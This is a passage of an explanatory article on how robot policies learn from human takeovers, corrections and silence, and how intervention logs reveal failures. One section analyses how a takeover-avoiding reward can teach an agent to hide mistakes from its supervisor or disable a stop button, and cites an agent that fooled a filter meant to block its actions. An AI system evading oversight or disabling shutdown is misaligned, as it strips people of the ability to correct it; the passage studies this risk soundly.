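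Real people timed their takeovers well enough for a robot arm to learn two real tasks. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes in total, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in 100% of attempts. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

### Letting the outcome judge the correction

If a camera can check whether the mug is on the shelf, a task reward can show whether the person's correction was good. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which uses this approach. According to *ReF-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL keeps demonstrations and corrections in replay buffers, which store past steps so that a reinforcement learning algorithm can train on them repeatedly. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions somebody else chose. It raises the value of a correction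 that leads to a shelved mug and lowers the value of one that leads to a broken mug. The robot can also find a quicker grip than the person's.

These methods can require only modest human effort. *ReF-HIL* compared such methods on five real tasks, starting training with 20 successful demonstrations per task and continuing it with human corrections made using a 3D mouse.

Corrections can also guide practice without serving as examples to copy. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a small network adds adjustments to the commands of a fixed policy. People corrected eight to ten attempts per task. The network learned when to adjust by training on the five steps before each correction. The corrections themselves indicated which two or three combinations of joint movements were worth trying on a seven-joint arm. The robot then practised on its own, and a task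 reward determined the final adjustment.

Across three precise tasks, such as inserting a marker into a groove, successes rose from 12 to 27 out of 36 attempts. A network that copied the corrections directly succeeded in 11. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copying network had to learn movements in all seven joints. When Singh and colleagues restricted it to the same combinations of joint movements, it still made much larger adjustments than the network that had practised. They report no success rate for that version.

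A detector trained on the steps before the takeover switched on in all ten attempts without a person. One trained on the corrected steps never switched on, because the robot never reached the states that a person's help had created.

### RECAP: good and bad steps with labels

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own practice on a larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the method, called RECAP, and the vision-language-action model they trained with it. Each round has four steps:

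1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and takes over in some of them.
2. A value function, a separate network, learns to predict how the rest of an attempt will go.
3. The computer uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with their labels.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. If success is certain, the value V of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. The network predicts V from the camera images and the instruction, as a probability distribution over 201 possible values.

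The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with the outcome one second, or 50 steps, later:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose V is −300 as the gripper approaches the mug. If V is −240 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 240 + 300 = 10, so the robot is progressing faster than expected. If the gripper has stopped short and V is still −300, the advantage is −50. This is how the method finds mistakes that cause trouble only later. In an example from Physical Intelligence's own account, *π*0.6* (2025), a robot fails to insert the filter holder of an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A good value function drops at the grasp, so the method identifies the grasp as the mistake.

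Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to 10% because the policy was already reliable but slow. During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input, and in use it always receives "Advantage: positive".

Suppose that in all the data the gripper moves on to the handle 30% of the time and closes too early 70% of the time, but that among positive actions it moves on 60% of the time. A policy that receives "positive" then moves on 60% of the time. Engineers can strengthen the effect by combining the policy's probabilities with and without the label:

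p(a) ∝ p(a without label) × [p(a with "positive") / p(a without label)]^β

The probability of moving on is 60% with β = 1 and 84% with β = 2. High values of β could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so the team relied mainly on the threshold.

RECAP labels every human correction "positive" without using the value function's estimate of its advantage. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, though they acknowledge that experts don't always do so. RECAP judges only the robot's actions by their results, whereas HIL-SERL judges the person's actions that way too.

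The methods use the four segments of the mug attempt as follows:

| Method | Autonomous | Just before the takeover | Corrected | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discards | Discards, but records doubt at the takeover | Copies | Discards |
| ThriftyDAgger | Trains risk estimate | Trains risk estimate | Copies, and trains risk estimate | Trains risk estimate |
| Sirius | Copies | Copies with low weight | Copies with high weight | Copies |
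| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 at the last step | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| HIL-SERL | Judges by task reward | Judges by task reward | Judges by task reward | Judges by task reward |
| Singh and colleagues | Learns when not to adjust | Learns when to adjust | Learns which movements to try | Learns when not to adjust |
| RECAP | Labels by advantage | Labels by advantage | Always labels "positive" | Labels by advantage |

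### What the corrections contributed

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. Their main measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. On espresso and varied laundry, RECAP doubled throughput and halved failures compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

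For box assembly, each of two rounds consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot then folded the box in about 90% of attempts and labelled it in about 90%, within a ten-minute limit.

Other tests succeeded without corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts raised throughput by 50%. The team also tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, and the paper attributes this to reinforcement learning "without any intervention data". But its appendix lists 658 correction episodes and about 1,000 autonomous ones in the data collected for this test. A 2026 version of the paper repeats that the robot learned only from autonomous attempts. If that is correct,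 the result shows that a robot can unlearn a specific mistake without anyone demonstrating the alternative, as long as it sometimes gets the task right by itself.

In the 2026 version, Amin and colleagues also trained a model on demonstrations and corrections but no autonomous attempts, and it did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts. This result is weak evidence about the value of corrections, because the improvement rounds on that task reportedly used none. The team says that the balance between corrections and autonomous attempts depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best. The paper lacks an experiment that removes only the corrections on a hard task such as espresso, where the team collected 429 attempts with corrections and 414 without.

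Physical Intelligence's view is that corrections mostly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find alone. Interruptions disturb the task, and corrections vary in quality and do little to improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. As the T-shirt policy approached the human operator's speed, the operator found it hard to give useful corrections. The company compares corrections to coaching, which helps an athlete only up to a point and cannot replace practice. This view fits the results, but the company has a commercial interest in robots that improve without much human labour.

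### Avoiding the mistake or avoiding the interruption

One objection to RLIF is that its reward teaches the robot to avoid interruptions instead of mistakes. The reward is highest when nobody takes over, which can happen because the robot works well or because nobody notices that it doesn't. Suppose an arm misses a mug's handle in 30% of attempts and would then knock over and break the mug. If the person can see the gripper, they take over each time, and the average reward is −0.3. If the arm approaches from behind a cereal box, the person doesn't notice the misses, and the reward is 0. An arm that hovers motionless also gets 0, unless the person treats idleness as a reason to take over.

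*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what a policy learns when somebody sometimes replaces its actions. It finds that with some algorithms, the policy can learn to resist interruptions even if the reward doesn't penalize them.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for carrying a mug over an open laptop to the shelf, but a person stops it half the time. The robot can go straight to the mug and carry it at step 2, or disable the stop button first and carry it at step 3. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

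| What the algorithm counts | Go straight to the mug | Disable the button first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of whole attempts, as in evolution strategies | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disable |
| Next action actually carried out, as in ordinary Sarsa | 0.45 | 0.81 | Disable |
| Best next action, as in Q-learning | 0.90 | 0.81 | Go straight |
| Next action the policy chose, as in a variant of Sarsa | 0.90 | 0.81 | Go straight |

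Q-learning ignores the person because of how it calculates the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The formula assumes that the robot will be able to carry out the best next action, so it leaves out the chance of an interruption. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is the best one for a world without interruptions. Because a robot following this policy plans as if every command will work, it has no incentive to hide from a supervisor or disable a button, but it also fails to avoid damage to its own motors.

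Ignoring takeovers also prevents the robot from relying on them. If a person always takes over when the arm stops short of the handle, the mug still reaches the shelf, and an algorithm that scores whole attempts barely penalizes stopping short. RECAP could have a mild form of this problem, because its value function learns partly from attempts that a person rescued. The many autonomous attempts, in which nobody corrects the mistake, should limit the effect.

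But choosing Q-learning doesn't answer the objection to RLIF, because Langlois and Everitt assume a reward for the task itself, whereas RLIF's reward depends on whether a human takes over. If the only reward in the laptop example were −1 for an interruption, going straight to the mug would average −0.5 and disabling the button would score 0, so Q-learning would learn to disable the button too.

The danger depends on how many ways the robot has to avoid a takeover without doing its task. An arm that fits a peg in front of its operator has few, and RLIF's 100% success rate on that task measures inserted pegs rather than avoided takeovers. An agent with more ways to avoid takeovers may use them. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool an automatic filter that was supposed to block its bad actions.

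Adding a task reward reduces the incentive to hide. If the reward is 1 for a shelved mug and −2 for a broken one, approaching from behind the cereal box gives an average reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. When the approach is in full view, the person rescues every miss, so the average is 1 minus 0.3 times the takeover penalty. With a penalty of 1, the average is 0.7, and hiding gives a higher average only if the penalty is greater than 3.

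## What the timing of an intervention says

In the mug example, the person left the robot alone for 50 steps and took over at step 51. RLIF converts both facts into rewards, but it has no model of why the person waited until then. Other methods model the person's decision at every step and work backwards to what the person wants. They can therefore learn from the long stretches in which the person does nothing. That silence is evidence of approval only if four things are true:

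1. The person is watching.
2. They see the problem.
3. They can act in time.
4. They step in when the harm they expect outweighs the effort, and otherwise leave the robot alone.

If the gripper stops 2 cm short of a mug's handle and nobody takes over, the person may have thought the error didn't matter. They may also have been looking at their phone, had their view blocked, reached for the controller too late, or decided that a cheap mug wasn't worth intervening for. A takeover is less ambiguous because it shows at least that the person was watching and disliked something, though it can still come late or be unnecessary.

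### Silence as "good enough"

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, built a method called expert intervention learning on these assumptions. They suppose that the person considers some combinations of state and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot learns a cost function Q(s, a), which is low for good actions, and each part of the recording constrains it:

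| Steps in the mug attempt | Who acts | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Robot | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| 41–50, just before the takeover | Robot | Q(s, a) > B |
| 51–70 | Person | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

The threshold B can be 0, since only the order of the costs matters. The constraint on steps 1–40 is deliberately weak, so the robot can keep its own way of approaching the mug even if it isn't the best way or the one the person would have chosen.

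Training penalises each broken constraint by the size of the violation. Suppose the current cost function gives step 20 a cost of 0.3 and step 45 a cost of −0.2. Step 20 should cost at most 0, so the penalty is 0.3. Step 45 should cost more than 0, so the penalty is 0.2. If the person's action at step 51 costs 0.1 and closing the gripper costs −0.1, the penalty for that pair is also 0.2. Training adjusts the cost function to reduce the total penalty, and the robot then takes the lowest-cost action in each state.

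Spencer and colleagues use the no-regret argument behind DAgger to prove that the constraints on the robot's own steps are enough to learn a policy that avoids takeovers nearly as well as the best one available. A stop button would therefore be enough, without any corrections. Training on corrections alone, as HG-DAgger does, has no such guarantee, because a policy can learn to recover from mistakes and still keep making them.

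One test of expert intervention learning used a model car, a tenth of full size, that had to take a sharp right turn under human supervision. A policy trained by behavior cloning still hit things after 24 full demonstrations. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 223 steps of human control, and expert intervention learning needed 311. But HG-DAgger's car wove from side to side, because most of its training data were abrupt recoveries. Its steering had a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for expert intervention learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. In this test, learning from the times when the person did not intervene made the driving smoother but did not save the person any work.

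The method also saved work in simulation, but the expert there was a program that took over according to the same kind of threshold the method assumes. When the threshold was varied, a program that took over at every small flaw had to supply more steps and kept the learner from reaching varied states, while one that almost never intervened taught the learner very little.

### A probability instead of a boundary

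With a fixed boundary, a perfect action and a barely acceptable one look the same. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead calculate how likely a person is to intervene. In their model, the person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do themselves with what they expect the robot to do. If G is the gap in value between the two, then

P(intervene) = Φ((G − c) / σ)

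Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The threshold c represents the effort of intervening, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision. A robot arm speeding towards a glass jar on the edge of a worktop creates a large gap. With a plastic jar, the gap is smaller because a collision would do less harm, so the person is less likely to intervene.

With c = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, a gap of 1.0 gives Φ(1) ≈ 84% and a gap of 0.2 gives Φ(−0.6) ≈ 27%:

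| What the person does | Probability if the gap is 1.0 | Probability if the gap is 0.2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes | 84% | 27% | 3.1 to 1 for the large gap |
| Does nothing | 16% | 73% | 4.6 to 1 for the small gap |

Here silence is stronger evidence than a takeover, but only under the model's assumption that the person is always watching. If they look away 30% of the time, silence has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.16 ≈ 41% with the large gap and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.73 ≈ 81% with the small one, so it favours the small gap by only 2 to 1. A takeover still favours the large gap by 3.1 to 1.

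The error grows over many steps, because people look away for longer than a tenth of a second at a time. If they miss 30% of attempts completely, the probability of silence is at least 30% however badly the robot behaves, so silence of any length can favour the small gap by at most 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 to 1. Treating each step as a separate decision would instead make ten silent steps favour the small gap by 4.6¹⁰, or about four million to one.

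MILE assumes that people choose actions by the noisily rational rule with β = 1. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log-probabilities, so MILE doesn't need a separate value function. Suppose the person would move the gripper further with a probability of 60% and close it early with a probability of 10%. Moving further is then better by ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.79. If the person wants to move further and expects the robot to close early, they will intervene 99.5% of the time. If they instead think the robot has a 90% chance of moving further and a 10% chance of closing early, they expect a gap in value of only 0.18 and will intervene 26% of the time. The robot may be about to make the same mistake in both cases, so a lack of intervention can also mean that the person trusts the robot too much.

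Training fits two networks at once. One represents the person's preferred actions and becomes the robot's policy. The other represents what the person expects of the robot and is needed only during training. Half the loss measures how well the networks together predict when the person took over, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the corrections.

In four simulated tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with HG-DAgger, Sirius, RLIF and others after at most 15 supervised attempts. MILE did best or tied for best on every task. Over repeated rounds on two of the tasks, MILE took at most ten rounds to match the expert that supplied the interventions, and then overtook it. However, the simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave MILE an advantage it might not have with people.

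A test with a real person is therefore more informative. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a tightly fitting hole, starting from a policy that could not do it. After four rounds of three attempts each, MILE's policy succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task without instructions on how often to intervene, and they intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than always guessing that they would not intervene, and better than an ordinary network trained on the earlier rounds.

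These predictions do not show how much effort it takes people to intervene. Adding 0.3 to both the gap and the threshold leaves the formula's result unchanged, much as different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned c and σ for each task, using values of c between 3 and 150. They also acknowledge that the model does not account for people watching events unfold, for instance when they wait for a failure that will be easy to fix.

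### Learning from a push

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing. Engineers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so an arm that carries a mug too high goes back up when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat it as evidence about the reward, which they write as a weighted sum of features such as height and speed. The robot first extends the push into a complete path by bending the rest of its planned movement smoothly in the same direction. It then updates the weights:

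new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Suppose the heights at all steps add up to 200 on the planned path and 160 on the bent one. With α = 0.001, the weight on height changes by 0.001 × (160 − 200) = −0.04. High paths now score worse, so the robot replans and keeps the mug lower for the rest of the same movement. The update has the same form as the gradient in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with the bent path in place of a demonstration. Unlike MILE, this method learns nothing when nobody pushes, because the two paths are then identical and the weights stay the same.

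Ten people pushed a robot arm to make it keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table, or move the cup around a laptop. An arm that learned from the pushes needed less force and less of the person's time than one that returned to its plan after each push, and it did the tasks better. People's average rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 out of 7, but they did not find the robot easier to predict.

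The tasks left the robot little room to misunderstand a correction. Bajcsy and colleagues had shown participants the desired path, and in each task the robot considered only speed and the one feature that needed correcting. In an ordinary kitchen, somebody who pushes the arm down might want the mug closer to the table or farther from a lamp. If the lamp is the reason, a robot with no feature for lamps would draw the wrong conclusion.

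### The options a person had

Jeon and colleagues treat pushes, stop buttons and silence all as choices. Their model consists of the set of options the person could have chosen from and a grounding function, ψ, which translates each option into a robot trajectory so that the reward can apply to it. For a push, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and ψ turns each into a bent path. The probability that the person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward of the whole trajectory.

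This account also covers silence, because doing nothing is an option and ψ maps it to whatever the robot was going to do. Suppose the only alternative is to press a stop button, stopping is worth 0, and β = 1. If the robot's plan is worth 1, the person stays silent with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 73%. If the plan is worth −2, the probability is 12%. Silence is therefore evidence that the plan is worth 1 rather than −2, with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to 1.

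If the person has left the room, however, the set of options contains only silence. They will stay silent whether the plan is good or bad, so their silence carries no information. A robot that assumes they can still press the stop button will update 6 to 1 in favor of a plan that nobody has seen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can't observe an implicit set of options, so it may assume the wrong one and draw worse conclusions about the reward.

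The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had when the person does act. Suppose somebody wants the mug 30 cm lower but can only push a stiff arm down by 10 cm. A robot that assumes they could have pushed any distance will conclude that they prefer 10 cm to 30. The first three conditions for reading silence as approval are about which options the person has, since someone who isn't watching, can't see the problem or can't act in time doesn't really have the option to intervene. The fourth condition is about how the person chooses among their options.

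### When people step in late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek had people supervise simulated cars in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) and saw several of these conditions fail. Some supervisors did not react in time. Others noticed the car slowly making a mistake but waited to see whether it would recover, and some took control when a crash was already unavoidable.

Late takeovers make worse training data. In a test with a simulated humanoid and a program acting as the expert, HG-DAgger's policy earned an average reward of 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly and 3,343 when it stepped in late, with datasets of the same size. A late expert, like a safety driver who brakes just before a collision, doesn't show the policy how to avoid the original mistake.

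Delay can be worse still for a method that treats silence as approval. On a crowded simulated motorway with human supervisors, the results were as follows:

| Method | Distance travelled (simulator units) | Attempts that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Expert intervention learning | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 928 | 34% |

When a person takes over late, some of the driving they allowed before then was dangerous. Expert intervention learning counted too much of that driving as good enough, and its car drove the fastest and always crashed. Late takeovers do not always make the method fail, though. On a roundabout, it completed 61% of attempts, about as well as HG-DAgger.

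Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). They treat the rating as the accumulated error the person was willing to tolerate. Suppose one stretch of driving led to a takeover at a tolerance of 3, and another led to no takeover at a tolerance of 2. The first must have contained more than 3 units of error and the second less than 2, so the first was worse. If the takeover came at a tolerance of 1 and the other stretch had a tolerance of 3, the two can't be ranked, because the first contained more than 1 unit and the second less than 3. A cost function trained on the valid comparisons then helps the policy avoid the states that lead to takeovers.

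When the researchers replaced the ratings with the tolerance they had asked supervisors to aim for, the distance fell from 928 to 706, which was still further than with any competing method. The method also learned from additional attempts made without a supervisor. Without these attempts, the distance was 833. At an intersection, where stuck cars often blocked the road, the method crashed less than HG-DAgger but completed no more attempts.

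Reaction time poses a similar problem for theory. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) assumes that the probability of an emergency stop depends only on the current state and action. Its experiments also include human reaction delay, which this model can't represent because a late stop is a response to an earlier state or action.

### People respond to progress

In both MILE and the simulated experts used to test RLIF, the decision to intervene depends on a gap in value at the current moment. Luo and colleagues usually set their experts to step in about 95% of the time once the gap was large enough, and cautioned that real people might behave differently.

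*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks, in 24 training runs. A separate policy, trained beforehand for each task, estimated the value of every state and action. By these estimates, the robot's action was about as close in value to the best one when people intervened as when they didn't. The recent change in the state's value distinguished these moments much better. People tended to intervene after the value had stopped rising or begun to fall.

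Suppose the estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between steps 20 and 30 of the mug attempt, then stays at 0.7 from step 40 to step 50 while the gripper hovers short of the handle. The person takes over because nothing has improved for a second, even if the robot's next action would have been a good one. This fits the earlier observation in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that people step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck. It also means that when the person doesn't intervene, the attempt may still have been making progress, but this is little evidence about the quality of any single action.

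The evidence has two weaknesses. The values came from a trained program, and people may judge a situation differently. A slow reaction to one bad action would look the same as a takeover after a period without progress, so the data don't fully distinguish impatience from slow reactions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding to build a simulated supervisor that intervenes with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another when it doesn't. They used it to rank six learning methods, and the order exactly matched the ranking from tests with real people. Simulated supervisors that responded to single bad actions, or at random, matched it less well. But the comparison covered only six methods, and the researchers had tuned the progress threshold on human data.

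### What timing adds to the correction

The largest of these datasets comes from 120 people who each watched a robot arm place 64 blocks in coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed slightly off target or towards the wrong hole. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses their 3,585 corrections to test whether the timing of a correction helps identify the hole the person had in mind.

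Suppose a person's first push is equally consistent with the red hole and the blue one. If people correct the arm at that point in its path three times as often when the goal is red, the timing favours red by 3 to 1. In the experiment, combining the timing with the position and direction of the first push identified the goal better than either alone when the correction came within the first 90% of the planned movement. Including later corrections made the combination worse than the push alone. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

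Many people waited until near the end to intervene, which limits how often timing can help. Their decisions were also hard to explain by the movement's efficiency alone. A model that used seven features of the motion so far, such as its direction and smoothness, predicted corrections better. Removing the distance to the goal even improved its predictions, perhaps because people judge whether a movement looks right more than how far it has left to go.

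The condition about effort looks doubtful too. Wang and colleagues report that, in their earlier analysis of the same experiment, people intervened sooner with robots that seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected them unnecessarily. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, so they had reasons to intervene that an ordinary user might not have.

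Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 of these corrections by turning each one into a set of comparisons. For the period after the intervention, they assumed that the person's path was better than the robot's planned path at each of 30 matched points. For the period before it, they assumed that the situation got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the next. Neither assumption requires the correction to be perfect. One network learned a value function from the comparisons before the intervention, and another learned one from those after it.

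The value function from before the intervention was better at forecasting when a correction would come. In tests on separate parts of the movement, its average error was about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the function from after the intervention, which was slightly better at inferring the goal. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single function for each. The results held for people whose corrections were not used to train the networks.

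Steady decline doesn't seem to fit the mug attempt well, because the first 40 steps went well. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that the value rose to a peak before falling, but this did worse on both tests. The experiment may have favoured steady decline, because the arm often headed for the wrong place from the start. A version of MILE adapted to learn values instead of a policy did worse than the combined method, and its inferences about goals got worse with unfamiliar people. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the value functions to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether a robot trained on them would need fewer corrections.

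## Intervention logs as a record of failures

A policy can learn from a takeover without any engineer finding out what went wrong. To find out which mistakes a policy makes, how often it makes them, and whether a new version still makes them, engineers have to use the intervention log as evidence, and they need more than a list of takeovers to do so.

### What a usable log contains

For the mug attempt with the takeover at step 51, a usable log would look like this:

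| Steps | In control | Policy's proposal | Executed | Reason control changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Robot | Approach the handle | Same | – |
| 41–50 | Robot | Slow down and stop | Same | – |
| 51–70 | Person | Close the gripper | Move 2 cm further, close, lift | Person saw the gripper stop short |
| 71–100 | Robot | Carry the mug to the shelf, let go | Same | Person handed control back |
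| Outcome | | | Mug on the shelf, with help | |

The policy's proposal at step 51 is the best evidence of what the robot was about to do. If the policy had proposed moving 2 cm further, the person would have interrupted a robot that was about to correct itself. To record that proposal, the policy has to keep running while the person is in control. In *RoboDoctor* (2026), a system in which an AI agent assists a robot policy, software computes where each proposal would take the arm before the arm moves. This preview shows only the intended motion, and the gripper might still slip after reaching the handle.

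The log should also state whether a person or a program triggered the takeover. If a program did, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting the program's specification and calibration data with the intervention rate, because a new threshold can change the rate even when the policy stays the same. HG-DAgger bases its doubt threshold on disagreement between networks, which is also worth logging.

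The record of the outcome must not stop too early. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the state revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging.

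Engineers can calculate several summary figures from such a log. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention. By its measures, the mug attempt has one intervention in 100 steps, the ratio of human to robot steps is 20/80 = 0.25, and the human steps occur on average 60% of the way through. Two takeovers of ten steps each would double the frequency of interventions but leave the ratio at 0.25.

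### Success with and without help

The mug reached the shelf, but the attempt is no evidence that the robot could have put it there alone. Suppose that in 100 attempts the robot succeeds alone in 70, succeeds after a takeover in 20 and fails without a takeover in 10. The success rate under intervention, which counts every attempt that ends in success, is 90%. The robot's success rate without help could be anywhere from 70%, if all the takeovers were necessary, to 90%, if none were.

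A policy can improve without raising its assisted success rate. If a new version still succeeds in 90% of attempts but needs a takeover in 5 attempts instead of 20, it is much better. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training robots with human help, therefore reports the success rate and the amount of human control separately.

### From takeovers to failure modes

A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, such as closing the gripper before it reaches a handle. An engineer can get from a log to a list of failure modes in six steps:

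1. Find where each attempt began to go wrong.
2. Work out what would have happened without the takeover.
3. Group the failures by cause.
4. Divide the number in each group by the number of chances the policy had to fail that way.
5. Collect new training data for the worst groups.
6. Retrain the policy and test it in the same situations, without help.

A problem can start well before the takeover, as with the gripper that slowed at step 41, or in a part of the system that nobody was watching. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. The State Assembly's paper traces the crash to small rounding errors, which a diagnostic check could mistake for a wrong location. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. If the log had begun at the collision, the crash would have looked like a steering error.

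For the second step, the engineer can put the mug and the gripper back where they were at step 50 and let the policy continue. If the policy's actions are partly random, the engineer needs to repeat this several times. If the policy fails in seven of ten replays, the takeover had about a 70% chance of preventing a failure. Nobody can safely replay a near-collision on a public road, so car companies have to simulate it, and the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

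Another option is to compare similar moments with and without an intervention. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) did this in simulations of a robot exploring an area. Under closely matched conditions, the robot explored on average 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it continued alone. This average cannot be used to identify which interventions were necessary, and the matched moments may still differ in ways that were not logged.

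The comparison is needed because a person's correction is not always better than the robot's action. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, a trained value function scored the human action above the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Grouping failures by cause is difficult because failures that look alike can have different causes. Gao and colleagues point out that a missed grasp is an outcome rather than a cause. The robot may have relied on an outdated position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late, and each fault needs a different fix.

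Raw counts can rank the groups of failures in the wrong order. If the arm drops 12 mugs in 400 attempts and 8 bowls in 40, it drops more mugs, but its failure rate is 3% with mugs and 20% with bowls. Bowls should come first unless a dropped mug does much more harm. The retest also needs enough attempts, because a policy that still drops one bowl in five has an 11% chance of getting through ten attempts without dropping any.

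### Building the categories automatically

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated the grouping without predefined categories. For each failure, their program picks out the video frames in which the scene changes, and a vision-language model suggests a cause. A language model sorts the suggested causes into categories several times, with differently worded instructions, and merges the results. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit.

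They tested the method on a set of robot failures in kitchen tasks, which experts had already sorted into eight categories. The method found counterparts to all eight, and it assigned individual failures to categories with an F1 score of 85.5%. F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of true cases found. Matching each explanation to the category with the most similar text scored 32.4%.

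The explanations were less reliable. They agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones, according to a language model's scoring. The list of categories can therefore be complete while the number of cases in each is wrong, which matters when an engineer uses the counts to set priorities.

The categories were still useful for choosing new data. A robot navigating simulated offices kept colliding with things like thin protruding objects and featureless walls. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 training samples in places with such obstacles, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from across the environment reduced it only to 34%.

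All the method's inputs were known failures or near misses. If an engineer applied it directly to takeovers, the inputs would include unnecessary interruptions as well as real faults, and the program would probably generate a plausible-sounding cause for both.

### A hundred takeovers

Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 attempts and takes over in 100. Replay shows that 60 of the takeovers prevented a failure. A review of the other 900 attempts finds 15 failures.

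| | Failure without help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 60 | 40 |
| No takeover | 15 | 885 |

Of the 100 takeovers, 60 marked a real fault, a precision of 60%. The supervisor caught 60 of the 75 faults, a recall of 80%. Without help, the policy would have failed in 75 attempts, or 7.5%, so the takeover rate of 10% overestimates the failure rate and the 1.5% of attempts that visibly failed underestimates it.

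The 15 is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because somebody has to check attempts in which nothing seemed to go wrong. If the engineer checks a random fifth of the 900 and finds 3 failures, the best estimate for the total is still 15. But a 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 40, so the supervisor may have caught anywhere from 60% to 94% of the faults.

### How supervisors distort the log

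A more cautious supervisor might take over 200 times in the same 1,000 attempts and prevent 69 failures. Recall would rise to 92%, but precision would fall to 34.5%. Anyone who counted only takeovers would conclude that the policy had become twice as bad. An inattentive supervisor who took over 30 times and prevented 25 failures would make the same policy look better, while missing two-thirds of its failures.

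Even an attentive supervisor misses some failures because nothing looks wrong, such as when the arm leaves a hairline crack in the mug. If the reviewer misses the crack too, the failure is in neither the 60 nor the 15, and the calculated recall is too high.

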